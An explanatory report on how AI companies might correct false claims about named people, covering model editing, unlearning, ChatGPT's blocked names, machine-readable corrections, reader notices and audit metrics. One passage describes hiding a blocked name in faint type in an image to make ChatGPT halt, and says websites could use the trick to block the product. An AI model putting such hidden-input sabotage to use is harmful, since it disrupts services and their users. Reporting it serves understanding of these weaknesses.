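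Researchers usually check an edit in three ways, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In Reed's case, they would first ask the model the exact question used to make the edit. Then they would ask a reworded version, and finally they would ask about unrelated people to make sure nothing else had changed.

An edit can pass these checks and still leave related answers wrong. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest building. When researchers then ask which country the tallest building is in, the model should answer France. For Reed, the equivalent question might be whether he is allowed to work with children. A model that no longer mentions a conviction could still answer that he is not.

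*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* also cites a test called QAEdit, in which edits worked less well when people asked natural questions, when the model answered freely, and when researchers made one edit after another. A chatbot with a steady flow of complaints normally operates under all three conditions.

Newer methods do better. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains a model to reason from the new fact instead of memorising a sentence. In tests on three models, the method kept accuracy above 80% for facts written as ordinary text and handled rewordings about 10% better than an earlier method. This is progress, but a teacher could not rely on the method alone if up to one answer in five could still be wrong.

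Any method that identifies people by name also has trouble with namesakes such as the two Reeds. Teaching the model that "Thomas Reed has no criminal record" might correct what it says about the teacher but make it wrong about the builder.

*Unlearning* removes a fact without putting another in its place. This seems to suit Reed, since the model needs no information about his criminal record. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe two ways it can fail. In "under-forgetting", the fact comes back when someone asks indirectly or in other words. In "over-forgetting", the model loses facts it should have kept. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews other work in which supposedly forgotten facts reappeared when researchers rephrased the question or translated it into another language.

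A model may also infer the deleted fact from what remains. If Reed's conviction has been deleted but the model still associates him with a trial and a release date, it can easily infer the conviction. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this by searching the model for facts that support the target and removing a small set of them, so that the model can no longer infer the target. The method improved results on two models. Peleg and colleagues also report a better balance between forgetting the target and keeping other knowledge, on three models.

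Editing and unlearning are improving, but neither is dependable enough to be a company's only response to a serious false claim. The company would also have to repeat the work for each new model, because it will probably train that model on much of the same text. Editing and unlearning make most sense as a supplement to the list of refuted claims, for a claim that a model keeps producing with search turned off.

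### When ChatGPT refused to write certain names

The crudest option is to stop a product from writing someone's name at all. OpenAI did this with several people's names, and the public noticed in late November 2024, when Reddit users found that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT show an error message and end the conversation. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

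OpenAI's practice of blocking certain names in ChatGPT probably began with Hood, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed misconduct at a company, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley had not sued and said OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, had apparently asked OpenAI to erase personal data, and the company responded by blocking his name, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

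OpenAI explained little about the blocks. It first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It later said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it lifted that block. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

A block takes effect immediately, works regardless of which model is running, and can't be avoided by rewording as long as the answer includes the name. However, the filter applied to ChatGPT but not to the versions of OpenAI's models that other companies build into their own products.

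The block mostly caused problems for other people. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who could not get ChatGPT's help sorting a class list because one student was called David Mayer. The block also let strangers sabotage ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website's owner could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

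Blocking the name Thomas Reed would remove the false conviction together with everything true about him, the builder and every other man of that name. People might also wonder what the product was hiding. A block is justified only as an emergency measure for a few hours, while staff trace the fault and write a narrower entry for the list. Even then, it would be better to block only statements about crimes committed by anyone called Thomas Reed.

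### Corrections that software can read

Publishers can label a correction in a web page's code as well as in its text. Many use *schema.org*, a shared vocabulary for describing pages to software. A newspaper that had confused the two Reeds could use three parts of it:

- The `dateModified` field gives the date of the latest change. It does not show what changed, so a fixed comma and a withdrawn accusation look the same.
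- The `correction` field holds the correction notice or a link to it.
- `ClaimReview` is for fact-checkers. It records a claim, who made it, and the reviewer's verdict. Another organisation could use it to mark the claim about Reed as false even if the newspaper refused to change its story.

An AI product could use these fields to find the error, delete its old copy and notify its readers. But there appears to be no public test of whether any AI product acts on the `correction` field, and the evidence on similar code is discouraging.

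In October 2025 the search software company searchVIU put eight made-up products on a web page and asked five AI systems for the prices. Some prices were in the visible text and others only in the code. None found a price that was only in the schema.org code, according to searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025*. Gemini found four of the eight prices and ChatGPT found three. Claude found none, even those in the visible text, so the test partly measured how well each system read web pages.

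Mark Williams-Cook got a different result when he put a fake company's address only in the code, in a deliberately invalid format. ChatGPT and Perplexity both found the address, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026). The two tests gave conflicting results on whether AI products read hidden code, perhaps because the products retrieved the pages differently. Neither test is evidence that the products understand the code as structured data. Software that parsed the format should have rejected the invalid code, and in *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, Williams-Cook objects to people who cited his experiment as proof that AI products do understand structured data.

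Search companies may still use the code earlier, when they build their indexes, a possibility neither experiment tested well. Google tells site owners that its AI features need no special schema.org markup. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, followed 1,885 pages that added such code between August 2025 and March 2026 and found no clear rise in how often AI products cited them. That study measured citations, but a product could in theory ignore the code when choosing sources and still check it for corrections.

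Retracted scientific papers are a useful comparison because journals mark retractions much more formally than newspapers mark corrections. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers retracted before October 2023 and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access, but all three were trained on data from after the retractions.

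The best model, GPT OSS 120B, recognised 29 of the 161, or 18%. Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B 19. All three missed the same 125 papers. When a model did report a retraction, its explanation was usually at least partly wrong. These models are now old, and Thelwall notes that products with web search can look up a paper's status. The results still show that a model can fail to learn the connection between a famous, well-documented correction and the original.

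A smaller finding from the same study is more encouraging. Thelwall's comparison set of other papers accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the models detected the retraction in eight of nine cases. Three papers are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a publisher should put the correction in the visible text, near the top, and treat the code as an extra.

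The models also wrote convincing retraction notices for papers that nobody had retracted. This was rare, with 55 false reports across 34,070 papers when the models had the full text. Even so, a company should never let a model write a correction notice from memory.

A correction that repeats the error creates a small risk, because software could extract only the false claim from a sentence such as "We wrongly reported that Thomas Reed, a York teacher, was convicted of assault". Google (2025) lets publishers exclude a passage from the extracts it shows with the `data-nosnippet` tag, and says that such limits also apply to its AI features. A newspaper could tag the sentence that repeats the error and leave the correct information untagged. For a withdrawn story, it could use `noindex` to remove the whole page from search.

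Fact-checkers already send some corrections to other companies' products. When Lead Stories' *Corrections Policy* requires a new headline, staff enter the story's address into tools run by Facebook and X, which then update the headline wherever people have shared the link. AI companies could offer publishers a similar tool. An editor who had corrected the story about Reed would submit its address with the old and new wording, and the company would refresh its copy and look for answers that had used the old version. The company should check that the request comes from the site's owner, because otherwise anyone could erase true reports by sending false corrections.

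### A right answer now and the wrong answer before

If all these repairs succeed, the next parent who looks up Thomas Reed will get an accurate answer, but the first parent will still have the false one. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (Liu, 2026) draws this distinction for a computer simulation of people who accuse others and later change their minds. It separates what someone says now from an *amendment*, which revises a particular earlier statement and is linked to it by an identifier. It also separates making an amendment from delivering it to the original audience.

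Most of what AI companies call fixing an error belongs to the first category. ChatGPT gives a better answer about Holmen today, but that change did not amend the conversation in which it called him a murderer. To amend past answers, a company needs to know which ones contained the claim, so each answer needs its own identifier.

An old answer can also cause new errors, because some chatbots draw on a user's earlier conversations. If the parent asks in June for help with an email to the school, the chatbot might repeat the claim about the conviction from its March answer. An amendment attached to the March answer would give the correction to both the parent and the chatbot.

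### What a company would have to record

A company cannot notify past readers of an error unless it started keeping records before it knew about the error. It needs to record only the answers that link a named person to a crime, an illness or misconduct, which a careful company would already be selecting for stricter checks. For each one, it would store the text, the date, the source pages, the model that wrote it, and the account or browser that received it.

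When a reviewer confirms that the claim about Reed is false, software would search these records for every answer that made the claim about the teacher, in any wording, and leave out accurate answers about the builder. Only people who received a false answer need a notice. Sending one to people who only searched for the name would spread the accusation.

A year is a reasonable time to keep the records. In England people generally have a year to sue for libel, and most decisions about a job or a choice of school are made within that time. A saved chat can carry a correction for as long as it exists. If the user deletes it, the company could keep only the answer's identifier and the account for the rest of the year, which is enough to send a notice.

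Even this limited record is sensitive, because it shows who has been looking up whom. A woman who asked a chatbot about a violent former partner would not want that partner to find out. Users also have some reason to doubt that only software will see their questions. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats. Constantin added that, under a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data has the duty to tell users. A company with a correction record should therefore explain it to users and let them opt out. It should also have software do the matching and keep the record away from staff who work on advertising or training.

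European law could make this harder. Article 19 of the GDPR, which might oblige a company to notify readers, also lets the subject ask who the recipients were, so Reed could perhaps demand the names of the parents who looked him up. The article applies only to personal data. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, whether an invented claim qualifies depends on whether it looks factual or fictional. The claim about Reed looks factual. Ideally, Reed would learn how many people read the claim and how many opened the notice, but not who they were.

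### Where to put the notice

| | Public log | Private notice | Note in the chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Anyone, but probably few of the original readers | Signed-in readers who open their messages | Readers who return to the conversation |
| Main strength | Outsiders can count errors, and the subject can show it to others | It reaches people who would never look back | It sits beside the false claim |
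| Main risk | It tells new people about the accusation | Someone else who uses the phone or account may see it | Many readers never reopen an old chat |

A note in the chat history should be the minimum, because it is easy to add and doesn't spread the false claim to anyone new. The company would leave the old answer visible, strike out the false sentence and add the correction beneath it. Deleting the answer would confuse a reader who remembered it and destroy evidence that Reed might need.

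For a claim as serious as a conviction, the company should also send a private notice. Unlike a Community Note or a Correx reply, it can reach people who neither went back to the claim nor shared it. The message on the locked screen should say only "We have corrected an answer you received in March." The reader would then open the full text:

"We told you that Thomas Reed, the York chemistry teacher, had a criminal conviction. This was wrong. The conviction belongs to another man with the same name. If you passed this on, please pass on the correction."

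This wording repeats the falsehood more openly than a public notice about a private person should, but everyone who receives it has already seen the false answer. It is also clear enough to forward to another parent.

Private notices will not reach everyone. If 1,000 people saw the claim, 600 of them were signed in, and half of those opened the notice, the correction would reach 30% of the audience. For people who were not signed in, a search company could show the correction the next time someone searches for Reed in the same browser, though on a shared computer that might be a different person.

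Reed might not want readers to be told about the error, because some will have forgotten the claim and a notice would remind them. The company should therefore ask him before it sends one, and tell him roughly how many people would receive it. If only Reed saw the claim, there is nobody to notify. Even if he refuses, the company should still put the note in the chat history, because the reader is also entitled to know that an answer was wrong.

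The public log can leave out his name. An entry such as "Confused a teacher with a convicted man of the same name; 1,000 readers affected, 600 notified" would give researchers and regulators what they need without identifying anyone. An unknown teacher in York probably would not want to be named, but a subject who wants public vindication, as Ashley MacIsaac might have, could choose a named entry.

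## How to measure whether AI products have adopted these norms

An outsider can judge how an AI company handles false claims about people by looking at its stated policy, its practice (what its staff and software do when an error turns up), and the results for the subject and for readers who saw the false claim. Each needs to be checked separately, because a company might publish an excellent policy but ignore complaints, or correct every error within a day through notices that hardly anyone opens.

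Anyone can check a company's policy by reading it, but checking whether the company follows it requires a collection of real errors. Checking the results also requires records of who saw those errors, which usually only the company has.

### A checklist for the stated policy

Two certification schemes for journalism already include rules on corrections. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of Poynter, certifies fact-checking organisations. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists 31 criteria, five of them on corrections. The Journalism Trust Initiative, conceived by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, certifies news organisations of any kind against 130 criteria, according to its *FAQ*. The text of the standard, *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019) from CEN, a European standards body, commits outlets to having someone deal with complaints, such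 as a readers' editor.

These rules convert easily into questions about an AI company, and two more questions are worth adding. Does the company set itself a deadline for settling complaints, like the 28 days IPSO gives newspapers? Does it regularly publish its results for each language and market, as the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, called on AI developers to do in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025)?

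| Question about the company's policy on AI answers | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| Can someone without an account easily find a corrections policy? | IFCN |
| Does it define which errors get a correction, and how staff handle serious ones? | IFCN |
| Does it commit the company to trying to reach people who saw the error? | IFCN |
| Does it tell people which outside body they can complain to? | IFCN |
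| Does it put a particular person or office in charge of complaints? | CEN |
| Does it set a deadline for a decision? | IPSO |
| Does the company publish figures on its errors and corrections? | EBU |

Judging by their public complaint pages, Google and OpenAI would both fail the third question. OpenAI would pass the fourth, because it refers complainants to their data protection authority.

A good score would not show that a company keeps its promises. The IFCN code partly addresses this by requiring members to follow their corrections policy "scrupulously". External assessors review compliance every year, according to Poynter. Poynter (2020) reported that the network was working with them on checking a random sample of each member's articles. But the code sets no minimum share of errors that a member must correct, and it doesn't require assessors to look for errors that nobody has reported.

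Under the Journalism Trust Initiative, a news organisation assesses itself by answering a questionnaire and publishing its answers. It can then pay an audit firm to check them. The certificate lasts two years, with a follow-up audit during that time. Readers who think a certified outlet falls short can complain to the outlet and then to the certifier, according to a Journalism Trust Initiative certificate (2025). The standard covers the "existence and functioning" of correction mechanisms, so an auditor should notice if nobody reads the complaints. But the scheme assesses procedures, not individual articles, so a newspaper that corrected under 2% of its flawed stories, like those in Maier's study, could probably still get a certificate if its procedures looked sound.

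Some outlets complete the questionnaire and go no further. *Trust and credibility*, guidance from the news industry technical standards body IPTC, warns that such disclosures are "merely assertions made by publishers" and that outsiders do not always check them.

AI companies could not join either scheme under the current rules. The IFCN accepts only organisations that regularly publish fact-checks. CEN's standard is for outlets that produce journalism and carry editorial responsibility for it, a responsibility Google disputed in Munich.

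### Four measures of practice and results

The checklist needs to be used with numerical measures. The four below all start from *confirmed errors*, which are claims about people that a reviewer has checked against evidence and found to be false.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correction rate | Confirmed errors that the company publicly corrected ÷ all confirmed errors |
| Median time to correction | The middle value of (date of the correction − date of the first complaint) |
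| Reach of a correction | People who saw the error and later saw the correction ÷ people who saw the error |
| Recurrence | New answers that repeat the claim ÷ new answers checked, after the company has said the claim is fixed |

Suppose an AI company confirms 400 errors about people in a year and publicly corrects 120 of them. Its correction rate is 120 ÷ 400, or 30%.

Suppose also that 50,000 readers saw the 400 errors, and the company later notified 6,000 of those readers. If everyone who received a notice read it, the reach is 6,000 ÷ 50,000, or 12%. If only half did, the reach is 6%.

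If every error had the same number of readers, the 120 corrected errors had 15,000 readers in total, and the company notified 40% of them. Its overall reach was therefore only 12%, which is the 30% correction rate multiplied by that 40%. Even if the company notified every reader of the errors it corrected, it would have to correct more errors to raise its overall reach above 30%.

The median correction time can mislead because it leaves out uncorrected errors. In this example, the median could be four days even though 280 of the 400 confirmed errors remain uncorrected. The company should also report the share of all confirmed errors that it corrected within a fixed period. If it corrected 90 of the 400 within a week, that share is 22.5%.

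Counting the time to correction from the first complaint measures how well the company handles complaints, but it leaves out the time the claim could do damage before anyone complained, which may be long. Counting from the day the claim first appeared includes that time. A company with good records could publish both figures.

Recurrence needs some statistics, because a claim can stay away during a test and return later. Suppose a company says it has fixed a false claim about a musician. A tester asks about the musician 200 times and never sees the claim. The observed recurrence is zero, but the true rate may be higher:

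1. Let *p* be the true chance that any one answer repeats the claim. If the answers are independent, the chance of 200 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰.
2. By the usual convention, the tester looks for the largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05.
3. The solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 0.015.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, if 10,000 people looked up the musician each month, about 150 would get a false answer. Dividing three by the number of clean answers approximates this upper limit, so a tester would need about 3,000 clean answers to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

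The calculation fails if the answers are not independent. An AI search product may store a summary and show it again. If the 200 answers came from only 20 separately written texts, the tester has 20 observations, and the true rate could be about 14%. Testers should spread their questions over several weeks, vary the wording, account and location, and keep every answer to see how many were copies.

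### Audits of AI answers about the news

No published audit appears to have calculated any of these measures for claims about people. Researchers have tested how AI products answer questions about the news, and parts of their methods would also apply here.

For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers included in the main results. Sourcing problems, such as citing a page that did not support the claim, were the most common and were significant in 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

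Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. A few of the questions were about people. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from, one of the lowest rates for any question. Some of these problems may have been missing context, which is less serious than a false statement.

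The BBC had run a similar test before, and in its own set of AI answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This probably reflects real improvement, but the second round also switched to the free versions of the products. If the 37% covers only the BBC's share of the main questions, it comes from at most 120 answers, and sampling error alone could move it by about nine points either way.

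Broadcasters compete with AI products for audiences, so they are not neutral judges. They also told the products to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The products have changed a great deal since mid-2025. But a reporter who covered a story is well placed to find mistakes in a summary of it. For claims about people, each newsroom could check answers about defendants in its own court reports, because its archive should show who was later acquitted.

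The best example to follow for a recurrence test is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published in October 2026. Full Fact's staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They rated the answers to 22 questions on criteria including accuracy, timeliness and consistency. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five.

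Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the most sensitive topics. But some models presented old information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Old information is especially dangerous for people who have since been acquitted.

Asking each model the same questions every day for ten weeks produces about 70 answers per question. If a false claim never appeared in 70 independent answers, its true rate could still be about 4%. This sample is large enough to catch a claim that returns often, but it could miss one that appears once in a hundred answers.

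In August, Full Fact (2026) described a trial even closer to what a corrections audit needs. Its staff asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity wrote about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. Researchers could use the same method for claims about people, by asking chatbots about someone before and after that person complains.

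A third experiment compared AI products with ordinary search, which readers would use to look people up if they had no chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the test, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story. In July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and also examined the AI summaries that appeared on three of the search engines.

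The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them, although results varied between companies. The chatbots' better result is impressive because the comparison favored search engines, which passed if even one relevant link on the first page did not uncritically repeat the falsehood. A reader could still have clicked a different link.

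An audit of claims about people should use the same comparison, because someone who searches for Anna Berg, the invented Leeds dentist, may find the court report about her namesake in Bristol and confuse the two women without using AI. It would also help to ask paired questions, such as "Does Anna Berg have a criminal record?" and "Why was Anna Berg convicted?"

NPR's strict marking would also be useful here. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it was right at the start, in its analysis and in its conclusion. In one case, Meta AI treated a false story as real and added a caution in the sixth paragraph, so its answer did not count. A denial from the person an answer is about would be just as easy to miss there.

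### Two audits nobody has done

These tests use questions that researchers or readers thought of, mostly about public events. To learn how often AI products make false claims about ordinary people, researchers need to show those people the answers about them and ask whether anything is wrong, much as Maier did with newspaper sources.

The survey could work like this:

1. Researchers draw names from a public source such as a professional register or recent local news, and ask each person for consent. They include extra people who share a name with someone convicted of a crime, because mistaken identity is most likely there, and adjust for this when calculating the overall rate.
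2. They ask several AI products about each person, using questions that an employer, a patient or a neighbour might ask.
3. Each person marks the statements that are false.
4. A reviewer checks damaging claims against court records or other documents, since some people will deny things that are true.

If a survey of 1,000 people found ten with a serious false claim in the answers about them, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That range is precise enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but comparing companies would take many more people. The survey would probably underestimate the share, because someone with a real conviction might refuse to take part, and so might someone already harmed by a false claim who wants no more attention. Software that splits answers into separate claims, as Xia and colleagues' did, could reduce the work for participants.

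The second audit would follow complaints about real errors found in the survey. With each subject's consent, researchers would help the subject complain through the company's ordinary public form, without mentioning the study. They would record the date and content of every reply and whether the company published a notice. They would then keep asking the same questions for several months to see whether the error recurs. To test whether corrections reach people who received the false answer, they could give it to volunteers before the complaint, immediately explain that it is false, and check whether the company later notifies them. This small test would at least show whether such notices exist.

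The researchers should use only real errors. Planting a false claim about someone to see whether a company removes it could harm that person if the claim spread.

A false claim can also disappear by chance, as the Overview about MacIsaac may have done. To allow for this, researchers could ask a random half of the subjects to complain immediately and the others to wait two weeks. If, after those two weeks, the claim had disappeared for 60% of the first group and 45% of the second, complaining would explain only about 15 percentage points of the improvement. Subjects would have to agree to the possible wait, and researchers should leave out anyone who could lose work because of it.

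The same project could test for the opposite mistake, removing true claims. Researchers could keep a list of well-documented convictions of politicians and executives and check every month whether the products still report them accurately when asked. If accurate answers became less common while the company upheld more complaints from subjects, it would probably be removing claims too readily.

### How good figures can mislead

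A company that corrects more errors may be making more of them, or it may be more honest about them. The New York Times published far more corrections after it made complaining easier. The correction rate, which is the share of confirmed errors that a company corrects, partly solves this problem, but a company can raise its rate by confirming fewer errors. If one company confirms 400 errors and corrects 120, its rate is 30%. Another that confirms 50 and corrects 45 has a rate of 90%, but it may have reached that rate by rejecting most of its valid complaints.

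Comparing the errors that outsiders find with a company's own list can help estimate what share of its product's errors the company has corrected. Suppose a company has confirmed 400 false claims by its product and issued 120 corrections. A survey then finds 50 false claims, only ten of which are among the 400. This suggests that the company knows about roughly 20% of its errors, so the total is about 2,000 and the corrections cover about 6% of them. The true share is probably lower, because striking errors are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the company's list look more complete than it is.

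Refusals can make a score too high or too low. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims had doubled in a year. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives more detailed figures.

| NewsGuard's test | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
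| Everything else | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. When the chatbots did answer, they became about a third more likely to repeat the falsehood, which is worse but much less than a doubling. If all their other answers were accurate, they also gave accurate answers more often. For claims about people, refusals would usually make a company look better. While ChatGPT refused to write Jonathan Turley's name, it could not repeat the false accusation against him under that name, so its recurrence figure would have been zero. Auditors should report refusals, and the share of true information that an answer omits, beside every recurrence figure.

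A company can also fix its answers to the questions in a test without improving anything else. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches on which its AI summaries had failed, those searches no longer produced a summary. Google said it had already updated some of its answers, and objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. In a complaints audit, the subject of a claim wants that particular claim fixed. The fix becomes misleading only when the company presents its improved score as evidence about its claims about everyone else.

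To keep companies from preparing for a test, evaluators usually keep some questions secret and replace the rest often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* used 2,100 questions over 14 days in February 2026, drawn from same-day reporting by six BBC regional services, so no company could have prepared for them. A test of claims about people could draw new names each time.

An AI product's reported error rate can depend as much on how auditors define an error as on how many errors there are. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The factual error rate is more relevant to someone whom an AI answer falsely says was convicted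 of a crime, and it would need to count only damaging errors.

Small tests also produce unstable results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and reported that they repeated falsehoods more than 28% of the time in January. Each claim made up a tenth of the test, so replacing an easy claim with a difficult one could move the result by several percentage points.

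Some differences between products reflect their access to sources rather than their quality. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* points out that the BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its website without permission, so companies that comply will cite it less, however good their search is. Similarly, a product that respects a newspaper's block cannot read the newspaper's correction, and may keep repeating an error from another site that copied the original story. Auditors should check whether a product had access to a correction before counting its omission as a failure.

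### Who could make companies disclose their figures

Outsiders can estimate the correction rate, time to correction and recurrence with enough effort, but they cannot measure reach. The BBC has acknowledged that the scale of AI errors about the news is unknown, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*.

Asking volunteers to share their chat histories could help researchers measure how common errors are in general, but they would learn almost nothing about the reach of one correction. Suppose a false claim reached 50,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. A panel of 10,000 users chosen at random would include, on average, about 0.6 people who had seen it.

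OpenAI or Google could publish the numbers voluntarily. Full Fact reported that Microsoft AI's chief executive told the BBC there is now broad agreement that AI companies should accept independent auditors with access to their systems. Those auditors would need to look at corrections as well as safety. They could take a random sample of confirmed errors, look up how many people received each one, and check that the correction notices went out.

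The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, is probably the best existing way to compel disclosure about search answers in Europe. Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create for fundamental rights, including privacy and data protection. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data for studying such risks. A study of false accusations in AI Overviews seems to fit. Google could object that the law covers *systemic* risks, not individual errors. Researchers would then need evidence that the errors are common, which the survey of named people could supply. The strictest rules apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large service.

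Data protection authorities can demand information from a company they are investigating. In Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, the Irish regulator could ask OpenAI how many users received the false murder story and whether it told any of them. But those figures would cover only one person, and the case is moving slowly.

US courts can order companies to hand over records during a lawsuit. If James Keene's case against Google continues, his lawyers could ask how many people saw the Overviews about a life sentence. Companies often persuade judges to keep such records confidential, so the public might never learn the number. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can require companies to submit reports without first accusing them of anything. It used that power in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots, and could use it to ask about corrections.

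A newspaper that licenses its articles to an AI company could insist that the company give it regular figures on errors in answers that cite the newspaper. The company would probably accept this more readily than a new law, but the figures would leave out claims from other sources.

For each error, the public needs to know only when the company learned of it, how many people saw it, how many of them the company notified, and whether the product repeated the claim later. If very few people saw the error, the company should publish a range instead of the exact number, so that nobody can work out who had been looking up a former partner or an employee. A disclosure rule would also have to require companies to keep records of damaging answers, because a company that stored nothing could truthfully say it did not know.

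Publishing error counts could make companies more reluctant to admit mistakes, since every error they confirmed would add to the total. Regulators should therefore compare a company's figures with the errors outsiders find, and treat a very short list of confirmed errors as a reason to look more closely.
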